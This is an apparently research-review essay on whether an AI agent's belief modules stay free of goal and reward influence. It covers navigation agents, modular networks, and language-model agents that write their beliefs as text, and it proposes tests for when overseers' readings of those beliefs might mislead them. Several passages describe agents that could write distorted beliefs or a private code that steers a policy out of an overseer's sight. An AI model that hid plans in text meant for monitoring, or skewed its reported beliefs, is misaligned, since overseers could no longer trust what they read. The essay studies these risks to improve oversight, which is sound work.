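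Each trial starts the agent at the centre of a large virtual plane, with a target 1 to 4 metres away and up to 35 degrees to either side. The plane has no landmarks, so after the target vanishes the agent has to track its own position from its joystick commands and noisy readings of its speed and turning. It earns 10 points for stopping within 65 centimetres of the target's centre. It earns about 3 points for stopping just outside that range and less for stopping further away, and these partial rewards help an agent that has only begun to learn. Every tenth of a second of delay multiplies the reward by 0.97.

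Each agent's actor uses its critic's value estimates to learn which joystick commands to choose. The holistic design is a single recurrent network of 220 units. In the modular design, a recurrent network of 128 units passes its output to a network with two layers of 300 units and no memory. These sizes give both designs a similar number of weights. The actor and critic can each use either design, which gives four possible agents. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent from eight random starting points, for 10,000 trials after an initial phase that ended when the agent succeeded on 20% of trials.

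Two restrictions enforce the boundary. The second module has no memory, and in the modular critic only the second module receives the current command. Training is otherwise end to end, so the error in the value estimate changes the weights of both critic modules.

All four agents learned the task, but those with modular critics reached near-perfect accuracy sooner and varied less between starting points. They also took shorter, straighter routes, which earned them more reward per second. More accurate beliefs explain only part of this advantage. Zhang and colleagues also gave an actor a belief computed by a fixed formula and trained it with a holistic critic, and this agent still steered less efficiently than the modular one. A poor critic can therefore lead an actor to choose badly even when the actor's beliefs are good.

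### The comparison with a Kalman filter

The fixed formula was an extended Kalman filter, which computes the exact posterior when all noise is Gaussian and the motion is linear, and approximates it when the agent turns. At each step the filter predicts the agent's speed from the last command and then corrects the prediction towards the observed speed:

estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction), where K = σₐ² / (σₐ² + σₒ²)

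Here σₐ is the typical error in the speed that a command produces, and σₒ is the typical error in the observed speed. During training these were 40 and 20 centimetres per second, so K = 1600 / (1600 + 400) = 0.8. If a command should produce 100 centimetres per second and the reading is 120, the estimate is 116. If the two errors were swapped, K would be 0.2 and the estimate would be 104.

Zhang and colleagues inferred each network's weighting from its behaviour. They built two reference agents around the filter, one with K fixed at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and increased the noise in the environment. The agent with K = 0.8 lost more accuracy when observations became less reliable, and the agent with K = 0.2 lost more when commands became less reliable. They measured these losses for 25 combinations of noise levels and correlated them with the losses of each trained agent. The modular agent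 matched the reference agent with K = 0.8 most closely, as it should have after training with reliable observations. Agents with holistic critics behaved more like the reference agent with K = 0.2, so they relied more on commands, the less reliable source. These agents needed either much longer training or a larger difference between the noise levels to correct this.

This is good evidence that the modular agent learned to weigh its sources correctly, but it comes from the whole agent's performance. Performance would fall in the same pattern if the recurrent module's output were distorted and the second module compensated.

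All the agents tended to stop short of the target's centre, because stopping sooner saves time. At full speed, stopping 60 centimetres early saves three time steps and raises the discounted reward by about 10%, as long as the agent is still inside the reward zone. The second module could produce this habit by steering towards a nearer point. The recurrent module could also produce it, by overestimating how far the agent has travelled. The route and the reward would be the same, but if the recurrent module were responsible, a preference for speed would have caused a false belief about position.

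### Steering with an unfamiliar joystick

The joystick gain determines how fast the agent moves for a given command. Zhang and colleagues trained the agents at one gain and then tested them, with their weights frozen, at 1.5 and 2 times that gain. An agent that repeated its usual commands would overshoot. To stop in the right place, it had to detect from its observations that the same commands now moved it faster.

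The filter equation shows why the learned weighting matters. Suppose the gain doubles and the target is 400 centimetres straight ahead. With K = 0.8, the agent estimates its speed as 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 times what it would expect from the command. The true factor is 2, so the agent registers only 90% of its movement. When it believes it has covered 400 centimetres, it has covered 444, which is still inside the reward zone. With K = 0.2, it registers only 60% of its movement and stops after 667 centimetres.

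Agents with modular critics made smaller errors than those with holistic critics. The fully modular agent's errors were the smallest and were comparable to those of two macaques on the same task. In a further test, where random pushes moved the agents off course, those with modular critics again performed better.

The modular agent's advantage depends on how closely the test matches training. Modular agents trained with unreliable observations learned to rely on their commands, and then coped worse with new gains and pushes. When Zhang and colleagues instead made observations much less reliable during testing, the holistic agent outperformed the modular one. The study therefore supports the claim that the boundary helps an agent learn the structure of its training task, but not the broader claim that it improves beliefs everywhere.

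The agents also appear to generalise somewhat better than they would in practice because of how the researchers chose which version of each agent to test. They saved each agent's weights every 500 trials and, for each kind of test, used the version with the highest reward rate on that kind of test. They did this even for the tests with new gains, although no agent learned from those gains. They used the same procedure for every architecture, so it gives no obvious reason to doubt the ranking.

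### Refitted and fixed decoders

To examine the beliefs more directly, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear decoder, a type of probe, to predict the agent's true position from the activations of the actor's recurrent module. For each agent, starting point and gain, they fitted a decoder on 1,400 trials and tested it on another 600. All the agents had small decoding errors at the trained gain. At higher gains, the agents that steered badly also had larger errors, which suggests that inaccurate beliefs contributed to their bad steering.

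Fitting a new decoder for each gain makes this result harder to interpret. Zhang's *Neural network modularity*, an online tutorial based on the study, uses the same approach, with one set of decoders for recordings at the normal gain and another for those at double the gain. A low error then shows that some linear formula recovers the position at that gain, but not that the formula stayed the same.

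In this example, the two agents drive straight ahead at double the gain, and each has actually travelled 400 centimetres. The example assumes that there is no noise and that the recurrent module holds the estimate from the filter equation.

| | K = 0.8 | K = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the module registers | 360 cm | 240 cm |
| Reading from a decoder fitted at the trained gain | 360 cm | 240 cm |
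| Correction a refitted decoder learns | × 1.11 | × 1.67 |
| Reading from the refitted decoder | 400 cm | 400 cm |

The fixed decoder shows an error of 40 centimetres in one agent and 160 in the other, while the refitted decoder shows no error in either. In the real task, agents turn and their inputs are noisy, so no single correction can remove every error. This may be why the holistic agents still had larger decoding errors after refitting. But a fixed decoder's errors could have been considerably larger than the published ones.

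An overseer would usually have to use a fixed decoder. Refitting it requires the true positions in the new situation, and an overseer who knew those would have little need for the agent's beliefs about them. The tutorial already provides recordings at both gains, so the missing test would only require applying the decoder from the trained gain to the recordings at double the gain.

The test with random pushes gives better evidence about the beliefs, even though it also used decoders fitted to its own trials. The pushes differed from trial to trial in direction and strength, reaching 200 centimetres per second forwards or backwards, and a decoder with one set of weights can't learn a separate correction for each push. The errors in the decoded stopping positions were negatively correlated with the pushes, as one would expect if the recurrent module took only part of each push into account.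 For distance, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.30 across the four agents. The pushes distorted the decoded positions less in agents with modular critics, and a change of decoder can't easily explain this difference.

### Which restriction makes the difference

Zhang and colleagues then separated the effects of the two restrictions. They built five critics, combined each with three actors, and trained all the combinations for 100,000 trials after the initial phase. Critics 1 and 5 are the holistic and modular critics from the main experiment.

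| Critic | Modules | Where the current command enters | What the architecture confines to one module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One recurrent | The only module | Nothing |
| 2 | Recurrent, then recurrent | Available to both modules | Nothing |
| 3 | Recurrent, then memoryless | Available to both modules | Belief |
| 4 | Recurrent, then recurrent | Second module only | Value |
| 5 | Recurrent, then memoryless | Second module only | Belief and value |

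The tests of these agents used three to four times the trained gain and stronger pushes than before. Critic 5 led to the best performance. It differs from critic 3 only in that its first module doesn't receive the current command, so withholding the command clearly helped. Removing the second module's memory helped only when the command was also withheld. Critic 5 did better than critic 4, but critic 3 did no better than critic 2 or the single network of critic 1.

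These comparisons show that splitting a network in two is not enough. They also suggest that the boundary helps by improving the critic's value predictions. Agents whose critics made smaller prediction errors earned more reward per second, with a correlation of −0.93 between error and reward per second. The critic supplies the actor's training signal, so a boundary inside the critic can improve the actor's beliefs.

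The most effective restriction, however, is in the critic, which the agent stops using once training ends. After that, the actor alone chooses the commands, and its belief module is the one an overseer would want to read.

### What the boundary leaves open

The second module cannot track the agent's position because it has no memory. This restriction keeps position tracking in the recurrent module, but it does not stop that module from also computing values or choosing actions, which is the leakage of concern here.

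Withholding the current command does limit the critic's recurrent module, but by less than it might seem. Let h be the history of observations and past commands, and a the current command. The value of a splits into two parts:

Q(h, a) = V(h) + A(h, a)

V(h) is the value if the agent issues its usual command after history h, and A(h, a) is the gain or loss from issuing a instead. V(h) doesn't depend on a, so the recurrent module has all the inputs it needs to compute it. It could also predict the usual command, π(h), because the actor computes that command from the same observations and past commands. Suppose that value declines with the squared distance from the usual command:

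Q(h, a) = V(h) − k(h) ‖a − π(h)‖²

The recurrent module could then output V(h), π(h) and the steepness k(h), and the second module would need to do only a short calculation. The recurrent module would contain the agent's expected reward and intended action without ever receiving the current command. Its 128 units would have plenty of room for both, since the state consists of only seven numbers (two each for the positions of the agent and the target, and three for heading, speed and turning).

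Withholding the command hides less information when the command is more predictable. After training, the actor always issues the same command for the same history, so a module that has learned π(h) can compute the command from the history. During training, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the commands so that the agent would explore. Commands range from −1 to 1, and the noise had a standard deviation that fell from 0.8 to 0.4. The actual command therefore often differed greatly from the usual one, so the second module had a substantial role. The boundary is thus strongest during training, when it shapes the critic, and would be weakest if someone used the finished critic to inspect the agent.

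The actor's boundary is weaker still, since both of its modules may help compute the command. The recurrent module might even compute the whole command, with the second module only passing it on. This is realistic because the holistic actor in Zhang's code learned the task using only a single linear layer and a function that limits the range to turn its recurrent network's output into a joystick command. The abstract that Zhang and colleagues published with their data describes an architecture that "largely segregates" the computations. The journal abstract omits "largely", which makes it less accurate.

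The researchers also decoded sensory, latent and motor variables from modules of the actor and the critic, and they attribute the agents' accuracy to how well the networks encoded these variables. They caution that the labels in their architecture diagrams show what a module can compute, which may differ from what it encodes. Finding a motor variable in a recurrent module would not reveal leakage, because the module receives the previous command as input and the next command in smooth steering will often be similar. The best command is also a function of the posterior, so decoding it is weak evidence of leakage for the same reasons given earlier for decoded value.

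The study measured how accurate the beliefs were and how well the agent steered. It did not test whether the recurrent module contained goal information beyond the posterior, and it could not have done so because it used only one reward rule.

The task would suit the earlier method of comparing copies trained under different rewards, because the Kalman filter closely approximates the posterior for every recorded trial. Researchers could continue training two copies of one trained agent, one with the original penalty for delay and one with no penalty, then replay the same recordings through both and read the positions with one fixed decoder. If the decoded distance was consistently greater for the copy trained with the penalty, and the gap exceeded the difference between copies trained with the same penalty, the copy's goal would have changed what an overseer reads as its belief. Starting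 from the same agent matters because separately trained networks can encode position in unrelated ways, and each would need its own decoder.

The filter-based agent would be a useful control because it computes its belief with a fixed formula that reward can't change. After the longer training, however, the modular agent performed better than the filter-based agent under large gains and pushes. This result alone isn't a sign of leakage, since a filter that still assumed the trained gain would no longer compute the exact posterior at a new one. But it does show that a protected belief module can be less useful when the environment differs from the model built into it.

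### Modules that form during training

Engineers can also let modules form during training and identify them afterwards. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) did this in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, using small agents in grid worlds. The agents had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, or go to the correct one of two keys. Their policy networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and no memory, and received the relative coordinates of every relevant object.

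The method assigns each neuron a place on an imaginary plane and penalizes strong or long connections. For a connection of weight w between neurons at distance d, the penalty is proportional to log((d − dₛ)|w| + 1), where the constant dₛ adjusts how much length matters relative to strength. During training, the method also moves important neurons to places that reduce the penalty on their connections. It later removes the weakest connections and trains the network further without the penalty.

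To find modules, Soligo and colleagues start with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding densely connected groups in a network. They then merge neighbouring groups for as long as this improves the sum of two scores. The isolation of a module is the share of its total connection strength that stays inside it:

I = W_internal / (W_internal + W_external)

If a module's internal connections add up to 9 and its connections to other modules add up to 1, its isolation is 0.9. The other score, correlation alignment, measures how closely the groups found from the weights match the groups of neurons that are active together. Merging raised isolation by 16.8% and alignment by 33.7% on average.

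The modules that formed handled different directions of movement. For example, one connected horizontal coordinates to left and right steps, and another connected vertical coordinates to up and down steps. With a strong enough penalty, the modules in the obstacle tasks became completely independent. The networks also increasingly gave more weight to the goal's position than to the obstacles' positions, and the success rate fell moderately. This resembles selection, because pressure to use fewer connections left some information that mattered for the task underused.

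Each of these modules takes in information about the world and outputs an action, so separating the network into modules didn't separate beliefs from decisions. A task that requires memory might produce a different division, because these agents could observe everything they needed and had no hidden state to estimate. Still, the key task suggests that a penalty on connections may not keep goals out of a belief module. The identity of the correct key is part of the agent's goal, and both movement modules continued to use it at every penalty strength.

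Neither score would detect leakage. Isolation measures the strength of connections, but a single weak connection can still carry a plan if the receiving module amplifies it. Neurons that encode beliefs and values should often be active together, so a grouping based on correlation could put them in the same module even if the belief were exactly right. For example, the navigation agent's estimated position and expected reward both change as it approaches its target. Soligo and colleagues also change a module's weights before running the agent, which gives more direct evidence of the module's effect on behaviour. In an agent like that of Zhang and colleagues, similar changes to the actor's second module could help show how much of the action it computes and how much it passes on.

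## Language-model agents that write down their beliefs

An investigator needs a decoder to read the navigation agents' beliefs, and refitting the decoder can hide errors. Some recent language-model agents write their beliefs as text before they act, so anyone can read and check a claim such as "the key is probably in the living room". However, reinforcement learning shapes this text too, and CycleGAN's street maps showed that a readable output can carry information its readers don't notice.

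*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the two-module design. It splits a language-model agent into a belief model and a policy model, and trains both for the same tasks.

### How Agent-BRACE works

Both models start as copies of one language model with about 3 or 4 billion weights (3B or 4B). After each observation, the belief model reads the goal, its previous belief text and the new observation, and writes an updated list of claims. Each claim has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The policy model reads the goal, the list and the latest observation, and chooses an action. It is not given the earlier history, so the list has to contain whatever the agent needs from it.

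The agents play text adventures. In Quest they move through rooms and handle objects in the right order, in Treasure they search a maze for a named object, and in Cooking they find a recipe and follow it. Singh and colleagues trained the agents only on Quest and tested them on 200 games of each kind. Before reinforcement learning, the belief model learned the format by imitating a larger model's lists.

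The policy's error can't flow back through written words as it flows through activations. The outcome of the game reaches the belief model through its reward instead:

R = format × ¼ (tracking + correctness + diversity + success)

A separate language model, the judge, scores tracking and correctness. Tracking measures whether the list includes new facts and drops outdated ones, and correctness measures whether its claims match the true state of the game. Diversity is highest when the list uses all the labels equally often. Success is a discounted reward for winning, and the format score cancels all the others if the list has the wrong structure. The policy model's own reward depends only on winning.

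Success is one of four terms averaged into the reward, but it can account for more than a quarter of the training signal. Training subtracts the average reward for a task and divides by the standard deviation, so terms that vary more count for more. Suppose the agent wins half its games, so success has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the other three scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 each. Success would then account for 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.03), or 89%, of the variation in reward that the belief model learns from.

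### Routes for goal information

The belief model in this architecture takes the goal as an input, and its prompt requires the list of beliefs to cover every goal-relevant object and the progress towards each sub-goal. Much of the effect is on which beliefs the agent writes down. In one Cooking game, the agent entered a pantry and wrote that the cookbook's location was unknown, although the observation hadn't mentioned a cookbook. A reader could guess the task from this, but the claim is accurate.

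The prompt's definition of "probable" is riskier because it covers anything inferred from "goal structure or strong pattern". Some of these inferences are sound, as when an agent told to fetch a brass key concludes that a brass key exists. But the definition also lets the belief model label it "probable" that the key is in an unopened chest, just because the agent could then complete the quest. A reader can't tell from the label which kind of inference was used.

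The prompt forbids plans, intentions, recommended commands and phrases such as "I should", but this restriction on wording isn't enforced. The success reward can still favour a list that steers the policy, for example by changing a door from "possible" to "probable" or by always putting the best exit first. The judge isn't instructed to look for plans, and Singh and colleagues don't report how often the lists contained any. Counting them would be easy, though finding none would rule out only explicit plans.

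The 4B agent's average success rate fell from 79.3% to 69.3% when the prompt defined "probable" by past observations and didn't require coverage of sub-goals. This version also skipped the imitation stage, and its belief model still received the goal, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the goal-related instructions.

### What the ablations measure

The table gives average success rates over the three kinds of game. The last row is for an agent that has no belief model and was trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions directly.

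| Version | 3B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only "confirmed" and "unknown" as labels | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Belief model rewarded only for success | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| No tracking or correctness reward | not reported | 75.3% |
| Frozen belief model | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| No belief model | 58.3% | 74.0% |

Freezing the belief model lowers performance by more than 20 points, so the model learns something useful during joint training. It may learn to track the world better, or to write in a way that suits this particular policy. A frozen model can learn neither, so the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

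With only the success reward, the 3B agent lost 1.5 points, a difference that chance could easily produce in 600 test games. This reward did not penalise false claims, so the beliefs written under it are the most interesting to check, but the paper reports belief accuracy only for the full 4B agent. The success-only agents may have written accurate beliefs, distorted ones or a private code, and any of these could have produced the same score.

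The 4B agent scored 18.5 points lower when trained with only the success reward. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that signals tying beliefs to the world are critical. But in their other ablation, removing just the two accuracy rewards lowered the score by 4 points, so most of the loss appeared only when the diversity and format rewards were removed too. Varied labels and a stable structure may have helped the policy more than true claims did.

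Without the accuracy rewards, success fell from 88% to 72% on Quest and from 81% to 72% on Treasure, but rose from 69% to 82% on Cooking. Success on Cooking may have risen because the belief model was free to write less accurate text that was more useful to the policy, which would be leakage. The judge's scores may also have discouraged useful claims, or the two training runs may have generalized differently to Cooking, which neither included. The success rates don't show which explanation is right. The most informative missing ablation would remove the success reward and keep the others, much like the stop-gradient designs that block reward gradients from reaching a belief model.

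### How far to trust the certainty labels

Singh and colleagues describe the beliefs of the full 4B agent as increasingly calibrated, meaning that the labels come to match how often the claims are true. The most confident labels support this. At least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" claims were true. But claims with the label "unknown" were true 68% of the time early on and 54% later. (The paper calls these periods both steps and stages of training, so it is unclear which it means.)

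The Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. Both figures are above the chance level of 0.25, the score for giving every claim a probability of 50%, although the paper says the score stayed well below that level.

Part of the problem is how labels are converted into numbers. "Unknown" counts as a probability of about 0, as if the agent had called the claim false. When 68% of the claims labeled "unknown" are true, their average Brier score is 0.68, whereas treating "unknown" as 50% would give 0.25. It is also unclear what makes such a claim true, since "The cookbook's location is unknown" could count as true simply because the agent hasn't seen the cookbook.

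The improvement may also come entirely from a change in which claims the agent makes. As the agent saw more of the game, "confirmed" claims rose from 21% to 52% of the list. If they were all true, the average score of the remaining claims rose from 0.40 / 0.79 = 0.51 to 0.28 / 0.48 = 0.58. If 5% of the confirmed claims were false, it rose from 0.49 to 0.53. Either way, the uncertain claims, where distortion would matter most, improved only slightly.

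The judge that decided which claims were true for this analysis also supplied the training rewards. Its correctness score handles uncertainty poorly because it marks a claim as incorrect whenever the underlying fact is false, even if the claim is labelled as uncertain. If a key is equally likely to be in any of four drawers, four honest claims that it is "possibly" in each drawer would earn one mark out of four, so the belief model would do better to leave them out. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that, when two answers are equally likely, such a judge rewards a claim that names only the true one, even though the agent could only have guessed it.

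### Checking beliefs against the exact posterior

Sin and colleagues avoid this by training agents in simulators that can compute the exact posterior. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups until it is ready to answer. Before each action it writes a belief line listing the remaining possibilities. If the agent has ruled out cups 1 and 3, the correct line is "Possible: cups 2, 4".

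The paper's main method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs, rewards an action according to how likely a teacher with the exact posterior would be to choose it. With two cups left, lifting one scores about 0 and answering "cup 4" scores −7.42, even if the cylinder is there. The reward does not depend on the belief line. But training changes the probability of the whole output, which includes both the belief line and the action, so rewarding actions also shapes the stated belief. A variant also rewards the belief line itself.

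This makes it possible to measure how action training affects beliefs. The table shows how often the line listed exactly the answers consistent with the evidence. HiddenGames contains new versions of the training tasks, and Pro-Worlds contains unfamiliar visual puzzles.

| Benchmark and model | Before training | Action reward | Action and belief reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames, Qwen3.5-4B | 47.8% | 60.3% | 53.3% |
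| HiddenGames, Qwen3-VL-4B | 46.8% | 41.0% | 56.9% |
| HiddenGames, Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.4% | 45.5% | 69.9% |
| Pro-Worlds, Qwen3.5-4B | 82.4% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Pro-Worlds, Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.1% | 69.3% | 81.6% |
| Pro-Worlds, Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.7% | 70.8% | 74.6% |

After training on actions, the line was exact less often in five of the six rows. The sixth was an exception because unreadable lines fell from 29.5% to 1.3%. The trained agents also explored for longer and reached situations that the untrained ones rarely saw, which could explain the drop in exact lines without any damage from the action reward. Sin and colleagues therefore compared the agents in the same games with the same number of answers remaining. While several answers were still possible, the trained agents' lines were exact more often in all nine comparisons. For Qwen3-VL-4B on the tabletop tasks, which include the cups, the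 figure rose from 45.8% to 85.3%.

There is weak evidence of distortion in the other direction. The trained agents' lines more often still listed several possibilities after the evidence had settled the answer. The reward penalizes an early answer heavily and an unnecessary extra step only slightly, so some of the caution may have moved from the decision into the belief, as in the charger robot that outputs 0.6 instead of 0.8. The later situations may also be harder to interpret. Comparing copies trained with different penalties for early answers would help decide between these explanations.

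The variant with a belief reward gives direct evidence that belief accuracy can rise without a matching rise in task success. In a comparison that used the same smaller set of training histories, the belief reward raised Qwen3-VL-4B's share of exact lines from 39% to 57% on HiddenGames and from 60% to 82% on Pro-Worlds. Task accuracy barely changed on HiddenGames (35.3% to 35.9%) and fell from 23.9% to 21.7% on Pro-Worlds. Even this reward scores a line mainly by the action it implies, with only a small additional term favouring the more accurate of two lines that imply the same action.

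The belief line doesn't fully determine the agent's action, because the agent also sees its whole history of actions and observations. When the action-trained Qwen3-VL-4B named a single possibility on HiddenGames, it answered 66% of the time if the evidence had settled the answer and 32% of the time if it hadn't. The belief line expressed the same certainty in both cases, so the difference came from information outside it. After training with the belief reward, the agent answered 98% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. Naming a single possibility had become almost equivalent to deciding to answer, although the evidence still allowed several answers on about half of those turns.

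Action training brought beliefs and actions into closer agreement. When the evidence was insufficient and their stated belief still listed several answers, untrained models answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, compared with 0.1% to 2.2% for trained models. But closer agreement doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate, since an agent could also achieve it by fitting its stated belief to its choice.

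### Checking beliefs against later observations

Most environments don't provide an exact posterior. ReBel, the method introduced in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead compares beliefs with what the agent sees next. It represents a belief as a set of yes-or-no statements, and its consistency reward is the share of checkable statements that the next observation supports. If the agent believes the key is in a box but doesn't open the box until later, ReBel stores the belief until then and rewards or penalises the step that produced it.

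This can correct a plainly wrong belief, but it provides little information about probabilities. If the key is in the box 60% of the time, "yes" earns 0.6 on average and "no" earns 0.4, so the agent should always write "yes". If a goal raised its internal estimate from 60% to 90%, the agent would still write "yes". The agent also chooses what to look at, and it isn't penalized for a false belief about a box it never opens. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs in their method aren't Bayesian posteriors.

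ReBel completed 93.2% of household tasks and 75.1% of online shopping tasks, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for a similar method that rewards only the outcome. It is uncertain how much of this improvement came from the consistency reward. In the ablation, adding it raised household success from 93.0% to 96.9%, but the full method averaged 93.2% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the beliefs were true.

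ReBel also puts plans into the belief on purpose. Its belief format includes the current sub-goal and a prediction of what will follow the planned action. In a published episode, the agent had to put a clean mug in a coffee machine. It predicted a mug at each of the four places it visited, but only one had a mug. This could be wishful thinking, but the agent also predicted apples, bread and forks at all four places. Running the episode again with an apple as the target would show whether the goal affected the predictions.

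In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) make the belief text a bottleneck by calling the same language model twice at each step. The first call updates the belief from the previous belief, the last action and the new observation, and the model is instructed not to mention future actions. The second call chooses an action from the task instructions and the belief alone. Any information about earlier steps that influences the action must therefore pass through text that an overseer can read. The bottleneck also strengthens the incentive to put a plan in the belief text, since the second call has no other access to the first call's reasoning.

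Without further training, success rates in this setup fell by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the same models given the full history. In many cases the belief text omitted something important or contained an error, such as a false assumption that a secret code couldn't repeat a digit. The method's belief grading samples several updates from the same context and rewards the more informative ones. In a collaborative coding task, a grader that measured how well past information could be reconstructed from the text cut the gap to full-history models from 21% to 8%. Such a grader detects omissions, but a text that preserves every observation could still contain a plan or a wrong probability.

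| Method | What the action step sees | What scores the belief text | Would the score reveal a shifted probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | Goal, belief, latest observation | Judge with the true state, label diversity, task success | Not reliably |
| Verifiable beliefs, action reward | Full history, belief | Nothing directly | No, but researchers can check it afterwards |
| Verifiable beliefs, with belief reward | Full history, belief | Exact posterior, mainly through the implied action | Only if the list of possible answers changes |
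| ReBel | Recent actions, belief, latest observation | Later observations | Only if a yes becomes a no and the agent checks it |
| ABBEL with reconstruction grading | Instructions, belief | How much past information the text preserves | No |

Sin and colleagues' simulators are therefore the best place to look for distortion, although their belief lines are too coarse to show most of it. For example, an agent that writes "cups 2, 4" might internally treat cup 2 as nine times as likely as cup 4.

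### A goal-swap test for written beliefs

A more sensitive test would change the goal while keeping the history fixed, as with the charger robot's morning instruction, and compare the probabilities the agent writes down. Singh and colleagues did not run this test, although Agent-BRACE is well suited to it because it takes the goal as an input.

Suppose someone hides a key at random in a chest, a drawer, a box or a basket. A scripted explorer opens the drawer and the box and finds both empty, so the exact posterior is 50% each for the chest and the basket. The belief model reads this record once with the goal of fetching the key and once with the goal of watering a plant. If it gives the chest a probability of 70% in the first case and 50% in the second, the goal has distorted the belief.

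Both prompts should list the same objects and state that the hiding place is random, so that the goal isn't evidence about the key. The scripted explorer also ensures that the recorded actions contain no information about the goal.

Each belief text becomes an input to the next update, so a goal can also affect the current text through earlier text. Replaying the whole history under each goal measures the total effect. Keeping the previous text fixed and changing the goal only for the last update measures the goal's effect on that update alone.

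Under the plant goal, the belief model might not mention the key, which would be selection rather than distortion. The prompt should therefore require probabilities for the same facts under every goal. These probabilities should appear in the text that the policy reads, because the model might answer differently if asked separately. Percentages are better than seven labels, which would hide small shifts.

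A language model's answers vary from one sample to the next, so the experimenter also needs a baseline from repeated runs with the same goal and with reworded versions of it. If changing the goal raised the share of histories in which the model favours the chest from 50% to 60%, an experiment with separate histories for each goal would need about 390 per goal to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Using the same histories for both goals would usually reduce this number.

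In simple games, the reference probabilities can come from a belief update outside the language model. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a system. Researchers write the update rules by hand, and the language model queries the result in words. The queries may reveal the agent's goals, but the update rules don't depend on those goals.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, describe another setting that could be used to test for leakage. They placed a language model in a text grid with a key, a locked door and a target cell, and estimated its beliefs both from its activations and from its answers to direct questions. They used one layout with one target, so their results can't show whether the target affects the beliefs. Researchers could test this by marking two cells on the map and changing which one the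 instruction names as the target.

Their results are also a reason to ask for the model's beliefs at several points in its reasoning. The model's preferred action typically settled about halfway through its written reasoning. A probe on its activations identified the exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. If the goal affected only the beliefs stated after the model had settled on an action, the choice of action might be shaping those beliefs.

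Researchers should run the swap on the model both before and after reinforcement learning, because goals may already affect a language model's estimates before that training. In Agent-BRACE, they could then compare the full version with the success-only version. If the goal effect grew during training, and grew more without the accuracy rewards, that would suggest the task reward caused the growth.

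Extra encoding needs a different check because the stated probabilities could be right while the wording carries a plan. A separate model could reword and shuffle each list, keeping every claim and probability the same. If the policy's choices changed much more than they do between repeated samples, it was relying on something besides the stated beliefs. Unfamiliar wording could also confuse the policy, so the experimenter should briefly train it on rewritten lists and see whether its performance recovers. If it does, the rewriting probably removed only details of style. A lasting drop would suggest that the original wording carried information the policy needed.

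## Belief models shielded from the reward signal

In most of the agents described so far, a mistake in a decision or a value estimate could change the weights that produce the beliefs. Designers can block these updates and train the belief module on a different objective, usually predicting what the agent will observe. This removes one cause of leakage, and agents built this way can perform well. But reward can still influence what the belief module learns, because it affects which data the agent collects and which version of the agent its designers keep.

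### How a stop-gradient works

Suppose a belief module has a single weight w and turns a cue x into the output b = wx. The decision module also has a single weight, v, and predicts a return of vb. If the actual return is r, the squared error is (vb − r)², and training calculates how quickly this error changes with each weight:

- for v: 2(vb − r) × b
- for w: 2(vb − r) × v × x

With x = 1, w = 0.3, v = 10 and r = 5, the predicted return is 3, which is too low. The slopes are −1.2 for v and −40 for w, so ordinary training would increase both weights, but w much more than v. Even if 0.3 was correct, the belief would rise above it because the agent underestimated its reward.

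A stop-gradient changes only this backward calculation. The decision module still receives b = 0.3, but training treats b as a constant, so the slope for w becomes 0 and only v changes. A different loss, such as the squared difference between b and what the agent later observes, then trains w.

If two belief modules start with the same weights and train on the same fixed recordings in the same order, with a loss that doesn't involve reward, they end up identical, no matter how much the rewards of their decision modules differ. The same guarantee applies to separately trained concept predictors, which leaked least in the bottleneck experiments.

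Shielding fails if the designers miss a path that gradients can take. *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026) describes robot models that predict both actions and future observations. One variant applies a stop-gradient wherever the future-predicting branch reads the action features, but gradients may still pass through the shared processing of context. An agent whose belief and decision modules share an image encoder could have the same problem.

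### Learning beliefs by predicting observations

In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018), Guo, Azar and colleagues trained recurrent networks on recordings of an agent that moved at random through simulated rooms and mazes. One version predicted the next image. Others used contrastive predictive coding (CPC), in which the network learns to distinguish the true future observation from one picked at random. The researchers then trained a separate network to decode the agent's position from the belief, without letting the decoder's error change the belief network.

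The agent's beliefs included uncertainty. In a small grid world, the decoded position stayed spread over many cells until the agent saw a wall at step 32. It then narrowed to three neighbouring positions, and to one about 20 steps later. But the researchers scored their decoders against the true state, not the exact posterior. The agent also had no task to perform, so the study can't show how useful the beliefs were for acting.

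Training a network to predict observations also affects which information it keeps. When Guo and colleagues placed two objects in a room, the network lost information about them as soon as the agent turned away. When touching an object instead sent the agent back to its starting point, the network retained the objects' positions. For the version of CPC that also received the agent's future actions, the decoder's loss on object positions was 0.086 with this effect and 0.164 without it. The objects mattered because they now changed what the agent would see, even though no reward was involved.

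A shielded module can therefore lack a fact that an overseer needs. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden coefficient controls how part of the observation changes over time. A simple regression on successive frames explained 81% of the coefficient's variance, but probes found no trace of it in models trained only to predict their next input. Using the coefficient would have reduced the total prediction loss by only about 0.3%. Adding an output that had to predict the coefficient restored it in one training run, where a probe explained 78% of its variance, but another run needed ten times as much weight on that output.

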